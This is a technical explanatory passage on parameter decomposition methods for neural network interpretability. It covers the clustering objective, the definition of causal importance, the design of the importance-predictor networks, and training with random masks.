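$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\big(\log_2 k+\alpha\, r_i\big)$$

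where $k$ is the number of groups, $r_i$ is the total rank of group $i$, and $s_i$ is the number of token positions at which the group is active. A group counts as active wherever at least one of its members has a causal importance above 0.01. The term $\log_2 k$ is the number of bits needed to name one group out of $k$, and $\alpha$ sets the cost of each rank-one piece that a reader then has to examine.

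Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that naming one takes 10 bits, and $\alpha$ is 1. Two single pieces, each active at 100 positions, take 200 × (10 + 1) = 2,200 bits when separate. If they are always active together, the merged group is active at 100 positions and takes 100 × (10 + 2) = 1,200 bits. If they are never active together, the merged group is active at 200 positions and takes 2,400 bits, so merging increases the total. (These figures ignore the small reduction from having one group fewer.) Merging breaks even when the two pieces are active together at about 17% of each piece's positions. With $\alpha$ at 5, this rises to 50%, so $\alpha$ largely determines how big the groups become.

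The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. It picks at random among the merges that give the lowest objective values, mostly from the best five or so, because always taking the best one could lead to a poor final grouping. It continues until only one group remains, then goes back to the point where further merging stopped lowering the objective.

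Bushnaq and colleagues describe several weaknesses. The algorithm only checks whether pieces are active at the same position in the text, so it can miss mechanisms that work across positions. For example, an induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier, and its query and key pieces might never be active at the same position. The researchers also didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully.

Another problem is that clustering happens after training. If two subcomponents form one mechanism, a fair test would shrink both by the same amount. VPD shrinks them separately, so it requires the output to stay nearly unchanged under more kinds of ablation than necessary. The researchers don't know whether this does much harm, but suggest that future methods could group subcomponents during training. They rarely used the groups in their own analyses because single subcomponents were usually interpretable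 without them, so those analyses provide little evidence about whether the algorithm recovers whole mechanisms.

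## What it means for a subcomponent to be causally important

Minimality and the clustering algorithm both depend on which subcomponents an input needs. SPD expresses this as causal importance, a number from 0 to 1 for each subcomponent on each input. It is the smallest fraction of the subcomponent that must remain for the output to stay nearly the same.

### From "removable" to a number

Bushnaq and colleagues treat a subcomponent as unused only if removing it, partly or fully, does no harm, whichever other unused subcomponents are removed with it. This is stricter than deleting one subcomponent and checking whether the output changes. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a short account of VPD, says that an unused subcomponent can be removed "(or not!)" without hurting performance.

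To make this exact, suppose that subcomponent $c$ has causal importance $g_c$ on an input $x$. Its mask, the number that multiplies it in the forward pass, is

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1$$

When $r_c$ is 0, the mask equals $g_c$, and when $r_c$ is 1, the mask is 1 and the subcomponent is untouched. With $g_c=0.2$ and $r_c=0.5$, the mask is 0.2 + 0.8·0.5 = 0.6. Multiplying every subcomponent by its mask and adding them up gives a masked matrix $W'(r)=\sum_c m_c U_cV_c^\top$. The importances are valid if

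$$f(x\mid W'(r))\approx f(x\mid W)\quad\text{for every possible } r$$

where $f(x\mid W)$ is the output of the network with weights $W$. Each subcomponent in each matrix has its own $r_c$, independent of the others. In a language model, each token position has its own masks too, so a subcomponent can be important at one word and unimportant at the next.

With two subcomponents, the permitted masks fill a rectangle. One corner is $(1, 1)$, which gives the original network, and the opposite corner is $(g_1, g_2)$, where both subcomponents are as small as allowed. The network's output has to stay nearly constant everywhere in the rectangle. With thousands of subcomponents, the rectangle becomes a box with thousands of dimensions, and SPD samples points from it during training.

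An importance of 0 means that the subcomponent's mask can take any value from 0 to 1, while an importance of 1 means that the mask must be 1. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of an importance of 0.95, which means that one can remove up to 5% of the subcomponent without much effect.

Setting every importance to 1 would trivially satisfy the condition, because no mask could change anything. The useful importances are the lowest ones that still satisfy it, so SPD penalizes high values. Unless training puts enough pressure on an importance to fall, a value of 1 is not evidence that the network needs that subcomponent.

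The small network from the start illustrates the definition. On the input (3, 1), the top row gives 1 and the bottom row gives −2. With masks, the output is 2·ReLU($m_{\text{top}}$) + 5·ReLU(−2$m_{\text{bottom}}$), which equals 2$m_{\text{top}}$. The top row therefore has an importance of 1 and the bottom row has an importance of 0. On (1, 3), the importances are reversed.

The less natural split with $t=1$ gives a fractional importance. On the input (3, 1), its pieces contribute (1, 1) and (0, −3). The first piece must be kept in full because the top number determines the output. The second only has to keep the bottom number at or below zero, and a third of it is enough, since 1 − 3·⅓ = 0. Its importance is therefore ⅓. Any mask from ⅓ to 1 gives the correct output of 2, while a mask of 0 gives 7.

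### Two pieces that cancel

Suppose an output is the sum of contributions from three pieces, +3 from A, −3 from B and +2 from C. If each contribution is multiplied by its piece's mask, the output is 3$m_A$ − 3$m_B$ + 2$m_C$.

| Mask on A | Mask on B | Mask on C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A weaker definition would require only that the output stay the same when all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents are deleted together. Deleting A and B together leaves the output at 2, so under this definition neither is important, and C alone explains the result. SPD's definition also covers deleting only one of them, which gives −1 or 5. Neither A nor B can have an importance below 1, because shrinking either one while the other stays whole changes the output.

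Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a similar pair in their 2026 paper on VPD and conclude that both pieces should count as important. The practical reason is that people will want to act on the labels. An engineer who deleted A because a decomposition listed it as unused would change the output from 2 to −1. The every-combination rule also rules out decompositions that amount to lookup tables of the training data, as a later section explains.

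The rule can seem harsh because it counts both A and B as important even though together they contribute nothing. If they formed a single component, the same mask would apply to both, so their contributions would cancel at every mask value and the component's importance would be 0. Whether a computation counts as important can therefore depend on how the weights are divided into components, and SPD can change that division during training. If A and B read the same direction and write along the same line, they can merge into one rank-one component that contributes zero, and minimality favors the merger. Otherwise they must stay separate, and both remain important.

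### Why not just measure activation or slope?

A subcomponent's activation takes only one multiplication to calculate, but it is not a reliable measure of the subcomponent's importance. In the hand-sized network, the input (3, 1) gives the bottom row an activation of −2 and the top row an activation of 1. The bottom row's activation is larger in magnitude, but the row has no importance on this input because the ReLU sets its result to zero.

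Bushnaq and colleagues use both activation and importance for the language model. Activation measures how strongly a subcomponent responds to what reaches its matrix, even if later layers suppress the effect. Importance takes the rest of the network into account. The researchers expect superposition to make subcomponents respond much more often than they are important, since a subcomponent will respond weakly to any feature whose direction overlaps with the one it reads.

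Gradient attributions take later layers into account, but only for very small changes. In the split with $t=1$, the piece with an importance of ⅓ had a gradient score of 0. Causal importance accounts for changes across the whole range from 1 down to $g$.

Attributions and causal importances also have different units. An attribution estimates how much the output changes, so it can rank pieces by the size of their effect. But if we require the output to stay exactly the same, a piece that adds 0.5 to it and a piece that adds 50 both have a causal importance of 1. To trace how subcomponents affect one another in the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues went back to gradient attributions, which they warn will tend to be too small when they pass through saturated attention.

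### Backups and other awkward causes

Most causal tests in interpretability rest on an idea that the philosopher David Lewis formalized in 1973. An event depends on a cause if the event happens when the cause does, and wouldn't have happened without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes where this test fails for neural networks. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If only one rock were removed, the bottle would still break, so by Lewis's definition the breakage depends on neither. Removing one part at a time failed for the same reason in the saturation example from the discussion of gradients.

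Causal importance avoids this error because it considers joint removals. If each rock contributes 1 and the damage can't exceed 1, the damage is min(1, $m_{\text{Suzy}}+m_{\text{Billy}}$). It stays at 1 for all permitted values of $m$ only if the two importances add up to at least 1, so at least one rock must have nonzero importance.

The definition doesn't always determine which of two subcomponents is important. Importances of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) can all be valid, with neither importance able to be lowered without raising the other. SPD breaks the tie with a penalty that raises each importance to a power $p$ and adds up the results. If $p$ is below 1, the penalty is lower when one subcomponent has the full importance, and if $p$ is above 1, it is lower when the two split it. Importance is therefore a property of a set of subcomponents, and one can't always calculate it for a single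 subcomponent in isolation.

A related problem arises when one part of a network can make up for the loss of another. Researchers have found attention heads that do little until another head is ablated, and then compensate for its loss. Similar compensation between layers is called the Hydra effect. Suppose a main part supplies the whole output of 1, and a backup supplies whatever the main part leaves out. With masks, the output is $m_{\text{main}}+m_{\text{backup}}(1-m_{\text{main}})$. Deleting either part alone leaves the output at 1, while deleting both gives 0. To keep the output at 1 for every permitted combination of masks, one of the two parts must have an importance of 1, and the other can then have 0.

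Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a subcomponent can be causally important even though the output doesn't depend on it in Lewis's sense. A more troubling consequence is that the definition would also allow an importance of 1 for the backup and 0 for the main part, although only the main part contributed to the output in the original run. Someone who wants to know what the network actually did, rather than what would be enough to produce its output, could get the wrong answer.

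How often this matters is unclear. Mueller notes that researchers have documented backups in language models, but had not yet shown truly simultaneous redundancy in a large one. When an effect has several causes, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one of them makes some visible difference. Mueller recommends testing methods on toy models with backups and redundancy built in. The toy models in the SPD paper weren't designed for this.

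Chains of causes are also a problem. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Surviving depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but surviving doesn't depend on the boulder. A network could contain the same pattern if one part added 3 to a signal and a later part subtracted whatever the early part had added, while the rest of the network contributed 2. The output would be $2+3m_{\text{early}}(1-m_{\text{late}})$. If the late part stays whole, the early part can shrink by any amount without changing the output, so the late part has importance 1 and the early part has importance 0. In the cancelling pair, both pieces were important because B subtracted 3 whether or not A was there.

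A list of the important pieces would then include the ducking but not the boulder. Mueller argues for keeping some causes that affect only intermediate steps, because an explanation can be hard to follow without them. Causal importance considers only the final output, so it leaves these causes out. The activation measure is one way to recover them.

### A mask that is also the ablation

Causal importances resemble the learned masks that some researchers use to find the part of a network responsible for a task. These researchers train a number for every weight or neuron, multiply the weight or activation by that number, and keep the parts required for the task. SPD instead uses the learned number as the lower end of a range from which it samples the multiplier.

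Suppose a subcomponent contributes 4 where the right answer is 2. A learned mask of 0.5 would produce the right answer, but the mask would be doing part of the calculation. A causal importance of 0.5 would require the output to be right for every mask from 0.5 to 1, so one value that happens to work is not enough. Bushnaq and colleagues list two other differences from earlier masking methods. Those methods typically learned one mask for a whole set of inputs, and they masked individual weights or units, whereas parameter decomposition learns which directions to mask.

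*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* shows how misleading a learned mask can be. The experiments used small language models with mostly zero weights and a pruning method that learns which nodes to keep. Completing a sentence about a named character with "he" or "she" took around 10 nodes. In a nonsense version of the task, the right completion was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found about 30 nodes that gave the right word more than 95% of the time. It had created a behaviour that there was no reason to expect in the original model. Even on sensible tasks, pruning changed what some nodes did. One node responded to male names in the original model but to female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned model.

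In a comment on the post, one of the researchers behind parameter decomposition suspects that cancellation is the cause. In a large enough network, a search can find important nodes whose removals happen to cancel out in the way the task requires. The commenter had seen similar results when pruning graphs of subcomponents, and recommends testing random or deliberately harmful subsets of the discarded nodes. The post's experiments don't include that test, so they are good evidence against the weaker definition but don't show that the stricter one would have fixed these circuits. Based on their own graphs, Bushnaq and colleagues write in their announcement of VPD that the importance of harmful ablations "casts some doubt" on most other methods for finding subnetworks.

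### Is zero a neutral baseline?

Removing part of a network means replacing its value with another, even if that value is zero. Mueller writes that researchers don't generally consider zero a principled replacement for an activation unless the activation normally rests at zero. They can instead use an average or a value from another input. *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines a total ablation as one whose replacement value carries no information about the input. Any constant, including zero, meets that standard.

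The choice between zero and the average can change the result. In the pruning experiments, zero usually gave much smaller circuits, and the post concludes that the average may have been more faithful. But the average can be a value the network never produces. For example, if the values of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average is at the centre.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that their method works on parameters and so doesn't need a baseline for activations. This is partly convincing, because the subcomponents add up to the weights, and the natural way to remove one from a sum is to multiply it by zero. But doing so also sets that subcomponent's output to zero, which may be far from its usual value. For example, a subcomponent that contributes between 4.9 and 5.1 on every input carries almost no information, and replacing its contribution with a constant 5 would do little harm.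 Replacing it with 0 could do a lot of harm, so the subcomponent would count as important on every input. This is correct in the sense that the network does use the 5, but it doesn't show which subcomponents distinguish one input from others.

Christensen and Smith (2025) extended SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, and they note that an attention head still attends to the text after all its query and key subcomponents are removed. Its scores are then all zero, and softmax turns equal scores into equal weights, so each of four positions would get 0.25. A head with no important query or key subcomponents therefore still averages over the text. For this reason, they don't compare the size of their decomposition with the results of pruning methods.

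### Does ablation disturb what it measures?

Christensen and Smith keep SPD's definition but call ablations "not truly causal", because the parts of a model affect one another. Deleting a part changes the input to everything after it, so later layers may respond in ways they never would in normal use.

Testing many combinations helps because it removes each subcomponent alongside many different sets of others. A low importance that has passed a thorough test is stronger evidence than a high one. If the output stays the same under every permitted combination, any interactions the ablations caused didn't affect it. But if the output changes, the subcomponent may have been doing useful work, or removing it may only have put the network in an unfamiliar state. Christensen and Smith list a better definition for computations with interacting features as future work.

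### Which inputs count?

Causal importance applies to one input at a time, but SPD learns both the subcomponents and the predicted importances from a dataset. The opening section showed how the wrong split can look right when the dataset has only two inputs. Christensen and Smith faced an extreme version of this problem when they decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences about athletes. Those sentences left most of the network unused, and they warn that training can create new computations in the spare pieces, so that these pieces would no longer explain the original model.

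The same danger appeared in the pruning experiments. The model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and the pruning data contained only pairs of opposite gender. On such data, a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. The original model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut. Yet across 77 successful pruning runs, the circuits often got almost all the same-gender prompts wrong.

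Bushnaq and colleagues see some advantage in this dependence. Decomposing a model on a chosen subset of data could take much less compute and may be enough for a narrow investigation. The importances would then support claims only about that kind of input.

### How close is "nearly the same"?

The ≈ in the definition doesn't specify how to measure a difference in outputs or how large a difference to allow. For language models, SPD uses the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. For simpler networks, it can use the squared error.

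Suppose the output in the cancelling example may move by up to 0.3. B can then shrink to 0.9, which raises the output by 0.3. Shrinking A to 0.9 or C to 0.85 lowers the output by 0.3. Only one of them can shrink that far, since together they would lower the output by 0.6. The pieces share this tolerance, and a different tolerance would give them different importances.

The balance between SPD's penalty on importances and its penalty on errors determines this budget, which has no explicit setting and can be large. In the language model decomposed with VPD, keeping only the subcomponents with importances above zero raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, and keeping only those above 0.5 raised it to 3.02. Mueller similarly complains that causal methods in general measure effects on a continuous scale, then use an arbitrary threshold to sort parts into causes and non-causes.

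Bushnaq and colleagues accept that their causal importances are mostly close to 0 or 1, while real effects vary in degree. They suggest training a function to predict the level of detail at which each subcomponent should be left out of the description. A reader could then choose between a short, rough account of a forward pass and a longer, more accurate one.

Superposition makes the tolerance matter more, because slight interference from unused circuits can add up. Suppose that 50 unused circuits each add 0.01 to an output and another 50 each subtract 0.01. Removing all 100 leaves the output unchanged, and shrinking each by a random amount typically moves it by about 0.03. But removing only the 50 that subtract raises it by 0.5, which violates the condition if the tolerance is 0.1. To satisfy the condition, the importances of those 50 circuits would have to add up to at least 40, for example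 0.8 each.

Such small effects seem to be common in trained networks. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread identified a connection caused by interference inside a trained transformer. It also found that removing the least effective 70% of the transformer's "virtual weights", the effective connections between features, raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the usual unit for loss). This was a single ablation, so it doesn't show how much the loss would rise if only the most damaging subset of those 70% were removed.

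Bushnaq and colleagues would prefer to call the noisy circuits unimportant. They concede that these circuits are slightly involved in the computation and that leaving them out makes an explanation only "mostly" faithful, but they think a much shorter description is worth that loss. They suggest asking which ablations people would realistically perform, and on which data, rather than requiring the condition to hold for every $r$. Someone removing a model's knowledge of biology, for instance, is very unlikely to pick exactly the subcomponents whose noise adds up on an unrelated sentence. How strict the test should be remains unsettled, and this became a practical problem when VPD introduced a direct search for the worst ablations.

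## The networks that predict causal importance

Nobody can calculate causal importances directly from their definition, because there are too many ablations to test. SPD used 20 subcomponents for the toy model with five features. Even if each one could only be fully present or fully absent, testing every combination would take about a million runs of the network for a single input. The language model that VPD decomposed has 38,912 subcomponents at every token position, and the number of on-off combinations at one position has more than 11,700 digits. Partial ablations make the number infinite. The subcomponents also change at every training step, so measurements would soon be out of date.

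SPD instead predicts causal importances with a second network, the causal importance function. This network takes activations from an ordinary run of the target model and outputs one number per subcomponent.

### Forty-nine parameters for each subcomponent

In the original design, every subcomponent has its own tiny predictor, whose only input is the inner activation $h$. A hidden layer of 16 units transforms this number, and the predictor adds up the results:

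$$g=\sigma_H\Big(b+\sum_{i=1}^{16}w_i\,\mathrm{GELU}(v_i h+b_i)\Big)$$

GELU is a smooth version of the ReLU, and $\sigma_H$, the hard sigmoid, clips the total to the range from 0 to 1. Each of the 16 hidden units has an incoming weight $v_i$, a bias $b_i$ and an outgoing weight $w_i$, so with the final bias $b$ there are 49 parameters.

Bushnaq and colleagues chose this design because it is simple and needs little compute. In the 100-feature model, each subcomponent has 1,050 parameters, and its predictor adds less than 5% to that number. In the five-feature model, a subcomponent has only seven parameters, and its predictor is seven times as large. For their deepest toy model, which has three layers, they gave each predictor 128 hidden units, or 385 parameters.

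A single number can be enough to predict importance. In the small network from the opening section, each row's inner activation is its result before the ReLU, and the row matters only when that result is positive. So a predictor that outputs 1 for positive numbers and 0 for all others is always correct for this network.

Without a hidden layer, a steep straight line cut off at 0 and 1 would come close to this rule. But a subcomponent may matter only when its inner activation is far from zero, in either direction. A hidden layer can produce the resulting curve, which is high at both ends and low in the middle, but a straight line can't.

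*Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an explainer from a 2025 research fellowship, plots the curves that SPD learned for the five-feature model. The predictors for the second matrix, which turns two numbers back into five, tend to switch on at a somewhat higher inner activation. The explainer attributes this to interference. In the first matrix, a subcomponent whose feature is absent has an inner activation of exactly 0. In the second, a neighbouring feature at full strength gives such a subcomponent an inner activation of about 0.31, and its predictor has to stay off at that level.

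### Why the hard sigmoid needed a leak

Bushnaq and colleagues wanted importances of exactly 0 and exactly 1 to be possible, so they used the hard sigmoid, which returns 0 for inputs below 0, returns 1 for inputs above 1, and leaves inputs in between unchanged. An ordinary sigmoid also outputs numbers between 0 and 1, but it never reaches either end. For example, it gives about 0.01 for an input of −4.6 and about 0.99 for 4.6.

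The flat parts can stop training from correcting the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the predictor's raw output, before the cutoff, is −0.5. The importance is 0 and stays at 0 if the raw output changes slightly, so the gradient is zero. Training then can't raise the importance, even if the network needs this subcomponent. Similarly, if the raw output is 1.5, training can't lower the importance from 1, even if the subcomponent is unnecessary.

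SPD's solution was to give the flat parts a slope of 0.01. It uses two versions of the function, one for the masks and one for the penalty on high importances, each with a leak at only one end:

| Raw output | Hard sigmoid | Lower-leaky version, for the masks | Upper-leaky version, for the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.005 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.005 |

The reconstruction losses have to raise importances that are too low, so they need a nonzero slope below 0. The penalty has to lower importances that are too high, so it needs a nonzero slope above 1. Letting the masks exceed 1 would do harm, because enlarging an important subcomponent changes the output.

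Masks slightly below zero seemed safer to Bushnaq and colleagues, who reasoned that if a subcomponent doesn't influence the output, it should usually be possible to scale it below zero without changing the output. This is true when the subcomponent reads a direction that is absent from the input, since any multiple of zero is zero. It can fail when a ReLU makes the subcomponent unimportant. In the hand-sized network, the bottom row gives −2 on the input (3, 1), which the ReLU sets to zero. A mask of −0.1 turns the −2 into 0.2, which passes through the ReLU and raises the output from 2 to 3. A raw output of −10 is enough to permit that mask.

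In their later work on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues found that negative masks made training unstable. They replaced the lower leak with a standard trick called a straight-through estimator. The masks now come from the plain hard sigmoid, so they never fall below 0, but training calculates gradients as if the function had a slope of 0.01 for inputs below 0.

It does so only for negative gradients, which push the importance up. If the raw output is −0.5 and the gradient at the mask is −2, the predictor receives −0.02 and its raw output rises. If the gradient is +2, the predictor receives nothing. Without this restriction, positive gradients could keep pushing the raw output further below zero, and nothing would stop the drift because the mask would stay at 0. Linsefors, one of the VPD researchers, proposed the restriction after Bushnaq noticed a problem with the previous version. The new estimator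 also largely removed some spurious splitting of subcomponents in the 100-feature model.

### Two banks and one number

A more basic limitation of the tiny predictors is that they can't distinguish positions where a subcomponent has the same inner activation. Christensen and Smith give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". Suppose the model is processing "manager" and attention can draw on both occurrences of "bank". The second is probably more important for the output. But if the two have the same activation vector, every subcomponent has the same inner activation at both positions, so its predictor must assign both the same importance, which will be too high for one or too low for the other. Giving the predictor the whole activation vector, an option Christensen and Smith also used, doesn't help if the vectors are identical.

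The two vectors differ slightly in models that add information about position to each token's vector at the start. Christensen and Smith acknowledge that their argument doesn't necessarily apply to the query and key matrices in those models. It does apply in models with rotary position encodings, which enter the calculation only after those matrices. In deeper layers, the vectors should also differ because attention has already mixed in information from the surrounding text. But a predictor that receives only the inner activation benefits from a difference only if it lies along the direction that the predictor's subcomponent reads.

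Separate predictors also can't base one subcomponent's importance on another's activation. Suppose an output is min(1, $h_1+h_2$), where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the inner activations of two subcomponents. When $h_1$ is 1 and $h_2$ is 0, the first subcomponent must have an importance of 1. When both are 1, either subcomponent alone is enough. The first predictor receives $h_1=1$ in both cases, so it has to output 1 in both. By symmetry, the second has to output 1 whenever $h_2=1$. Both subcomponents then count as important on inputs that need only one. Bushnaq and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem in 2025, writing that importance might depend on later layers and that predictors limited to one layer would then leave some subcomponents active unnecessarily.

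Christensen and Smith addressed this by putting a small, single-head attention layer in front of the predictors, which lets each position gather information from other positions. Learned position encodings let the layer use the order and distance of the tokens. The layer appends the gathered information to the position's own activation vector. Each subcomponent's predictor receives this longer vector instead of one number, so the two banks can now get different importances.

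The extra attention layer slows training. On a toy task with sequences of 1,024 tokens, the original design ran nine training steps per second. The attention version ran six with an optimized implementation and two without it. Christensen and Smith used the attention version for their toy transformer, but for GPT-2 small they used predictors without attention, which receive the whole vector at one position. They compare the speed of the versions but not the quality of the resulting decompositions, so their case for attention rests mainly on the argument about the two banks.

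### A predictor larger than the model

VPD replaces all the separate predictors with one transformer, which Goodfire calls the causal importance network. Earlier versions of VPD used several simpler designs, including MLPs that all the subcomponents shared.

At each token position, the network receives the activation vectors that enter all 24 decomposed matrices. In each of the target model's four layers, five matrices take in 768 numbers each and the MLP output matrix takes in 3,072, for a total of 27,648 across the four layers. The network rescales each vector to a standard size, joins the vectors and compresses the result to 2,048 numbers. Eight transformer layers process these numbers, and a final layer outputs 38,912 numbers, one per subcomponent. The straight-through version of the hard sigmoid turns these outputs into importances.

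This design removes both limitations above. The network receives activations from every layer, so it can take into account what later layers do with a subcomponent's output. It can also assign importances jointly, and so mark just one of two redundant subcomponents as important. Its attention works in both directions, whereas the target model can't attend to later tokens. A subcomponent at "bank" may be important only because of a later word such as "manager", which a predictor without access to later tokens couldn't take into account.

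The table of settings that Bushnaq and colleagues published is enough to work out the network's size:

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 27,648 × 2,048 | 57 million |
| Attention in eight layers | 8 × 4 × 2,048² | 134 million |
| Feedforward parts of eight layers | 8 × 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 | 268 million |
| Output layer | 2,048 × 38,912 | 80 million |
| Total | | 539 million |

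The predictor is eight times as large as the target model, which has 67 million parameters, and 19 times as large as the set of 28.3 million weights that VPD decomposed. Its biases add only about 0.1 million parameters. The original design would have needed only 1.9 million parameters, with 38,912 predictors of 49 parameters each.

Bushnaq and colleagues recommend making the predictor between half and twice as deep as the target model, and wider, because it has to hold information from all the target model's layers at once. They haven't studied the depth as closely as some other settings. They expect larger target models to need larger predictors. If the eight-to-one ratio held, a model with 7 billion parameters would need a predictor with 56 billion. Nobody has shown whether it would hold, but the predictor clearly accounts for a large part of the resources needed to scale up.

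### Could the predictor do the explaining itself?

A network with 540 million parameters can learn a lot about text on its own, so some of the structure in a decomposition might come from the predictor rather than the target model.

A similar concern applies to sparse dictionary methods. The part of a sparse autoencoder that determines which latents are on is usually very simple, often little more than a dot product and a threshold. A powerful network in its place might detect sarcasm from the activations and turn on a "sarcasm" latent, even if the target model never detected the sarcasm. In their 2025 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues mention this concern and argue that it applies less to SPD, which should in theory work with any method of predicting importances.

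An autoencoder's encoder computes the latent values used to reconstruct the activations, whereas SPD's predictor only sets lower limits for the masks. The masks multiply pieces that must add up to the target model's own weights. Bushnaq and colleagues later wrote that parameter decomposition methods "always stay within the confines of the original model architecture".

That isn't enough by itself, because a decomposition could contain artificial pieces that still add up to the right weights. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* gives the example of a matrix that copies two numbers. A faithful decomposition has two pieces, and most inputs need both. An artificial one has many pieces arranged in a circle, each of which copies only the part of the input along its own direction. For the input (0.6, 0.8), the piece that points in that direction gives the right answer by itself. The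 predictor only has to pick the matching piece for each input, and filler pieces that it always marks as unimportant can make the total match the original weights. This version scores better on minimality, since each input needs one piece instead of two. But the predictor is now doing part of the computation, and the target model contains nothing like the circle.

Random masks prevent this because they also switch on pieces that the predictor marked as unimportant. Suppose the piece that points along (1, 0) gets a mask of 0.5. It adds 0.3 to the first number, and the output becomes (0.9, 0.8), which is wrong. The predictor can't compensate, because it reads activations from the unablated run and sets the limits before training draws the random amounts. According to the explainer, the predictor can therefore be as sophisticated as anyone wants.

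This danger arises when the masks aren't random. Bushnaq and colleagues report that if they trained VPD with the importances as masks, almost perfect reconstruction would be "trivial", both in theory and in practice. They don't count this as success, because such a test isn't robust to "cheating". Christensen and Smith include such a loss alongside random masks because it helps training converge. The random masks should still penalize something like the circle, but the added loss rewards it.

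This is a good reply to the objection, but it depends on how thoroughly the masks are tested. At the extreme, a decomposition could contain one made-up component for every training input, each producing the right output for that input alone. The predictor would then only have to recognize the input. Requiring the output to stay the same under every permitted ablation rules this out, because the other components would interfere when switched on. But training can only approximate that requirement, and in the language model a long enough search still finds permitted ablations that drastically change the output. A large transformer that reads every activation has more ways to exploit whatever the tests miss, because it could probably recognize individual inputs. A predictor that receives one number could hardly do that, even if the losses allowed it.

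The predictor also affects how people interpret the subcomponents. To label them, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model examples of text in which each subcomponent was important. They told it to rely heavily on causal importance and to treat places with a strong activation but low importance as background. A label can therefore look neat partly because the predictor filtered the examples. If the predictions are right, the filtering reflects a fact about the target model, but it doesn't explain why the subcomponent matters in only some of the places where it responds. The predictor computes this with 540 million parameters that nobody has interpreted, whereas a simple autoencoder's rule for turning on a latent is easy to write down.

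Anyone can test the predictions by running the target model with the permitted ablations and checking whether the output changes. This test works better for importances that are too low than for ones that are too high. If the predictor marks a subcomponent as important unnecessarily, finding the error requires lowering that importance and repeating the test with many combinations of other ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues consider their predictor, a transformer, relatively simple for such a demanding task, and they suspect that better designs would be more accurate.

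The most useful missing experiment would be to decompose the same model with predictors of very different sizes. Bushnaq and colleagues list decomposition runs for the language model that vary the random seed, the number of subcomponents and the training losses, but not the predictor. If a much smaller predictor led to mostly the same subcomponents, it would be harder to argue that they were artifacts of the large one.

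## How training with random masks works

SPD trains the subcomponents and the predictor together, starting from random values. At first, the subcomponents don't add up to the target model's weights, and the predicted importances are uninformative. Training improves both, using the target model's weights and outputs as the reference.

### One training step

Take the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions. Each of its five inputs is zero 95% of the time and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed it with 40,000 training steps, each of which goes as follows:

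1. Draw a batch of 4,096 inputs and run the target model on them. Store its outputs and the activation vectors that enter each weight matrix.
2. Measure how far the sum of the subcomponents is from the target model's weights. This is the faithfulness loss.
3. Calculate each subcomponent's inner activation from the stored vectors, and let the predictors turn these numbers into causal importances.
4. Add up the importances to get the minimality loss.
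5. Draw a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every input, and set each mask to $m=g+(1-g)r$.
6. Multiply the subcomponents by their masks, add them up to get new weight matrices, run the model with these, and compare its output with the stored one.
7. Repeat the comparison with only one matrix masked at a time.
8. Combine the losses and adjust the subcomponents and predictors to reduce the total.

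The masked runs keep the target model's biases (constants that a layer adds after multiplying by its matrix), which SPD doesn't decompose.

To see what a training step corrects, suppose training is nearly finished but two subcomponents of the first matrix are still slightly mixed up. Each feature's column in that matrix gives its direction in the two-dimensional layer; call the first two columns $d_1$ and $d_2$. The second subcomponent should respond only to feature 2, but it also responds to feature 1 at a tenth of the strength. The first subcomponent compensates by writing $d_1-0.1d_2$ instead of $d_1$. The two errors cancel, so the faithfulness loss is zero.

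Now only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, and the predictors give the first subcomponent an importance of 1 and the second an importance of 0. If the second subcomponent's random number is 0.4, its mask is 0.4 and it contributes $0.04d_2$ instead of $0.1d_2$. The layer then holds $d_1-0.06d_2$ instead of $d_1$, so the output is slightly wrong. Training could fix this by raising the second subcomponent's importance, but that increases the minimality loss. Removing the stray response from the second subcomponent and the correction from the first fixes the output without increasing that loss, so training should reach this solution.

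### Getting a gradient through a random draw

Training the predictors requires knowing how a small change in an importance $g$ would change the loss. The random mask seems to make this difficult, because if a program drew a random number between $g$ and 1 directly, no formula would connect the result to $g$.

SPD solves this with a standard technique called the reparametrization trick. It draws $r$ first, from a range that doesn't depend on $g$, and then calculates the mask from both. Once $r$ is fixed, the mask is an ordinary function of $g$ with a slope of $1-r$. For example, with $g=0.2$ and $r=0.25$, the mask is 0.4. Raising $g$ to 0.3 raises the mask to 0.475, which is 0.75 times the change in $g$. If a larger mask would have reduced the error, training raises the importance $g$, and raises it more when $r$ was small and the ablation was severe.

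Random masks also let training correct subcomponents that the predictor has marked as unimportant. If the mask were equal to the importance, a subcomponent with an importance of 0 would drop out of the masked run. Changing its two vectors couldn't affect the output, so the reconstruction losses couldn't train them. With random masks, the same subcomponent is on average half present. If it disturbs the output, its vectors receive a gradient that reduces the disturbance. If the network needed it, its predictor receives a gradient that raises the importance, though the leak in the hard sigmoid makes this gradient only a hundredth of its usual strength.

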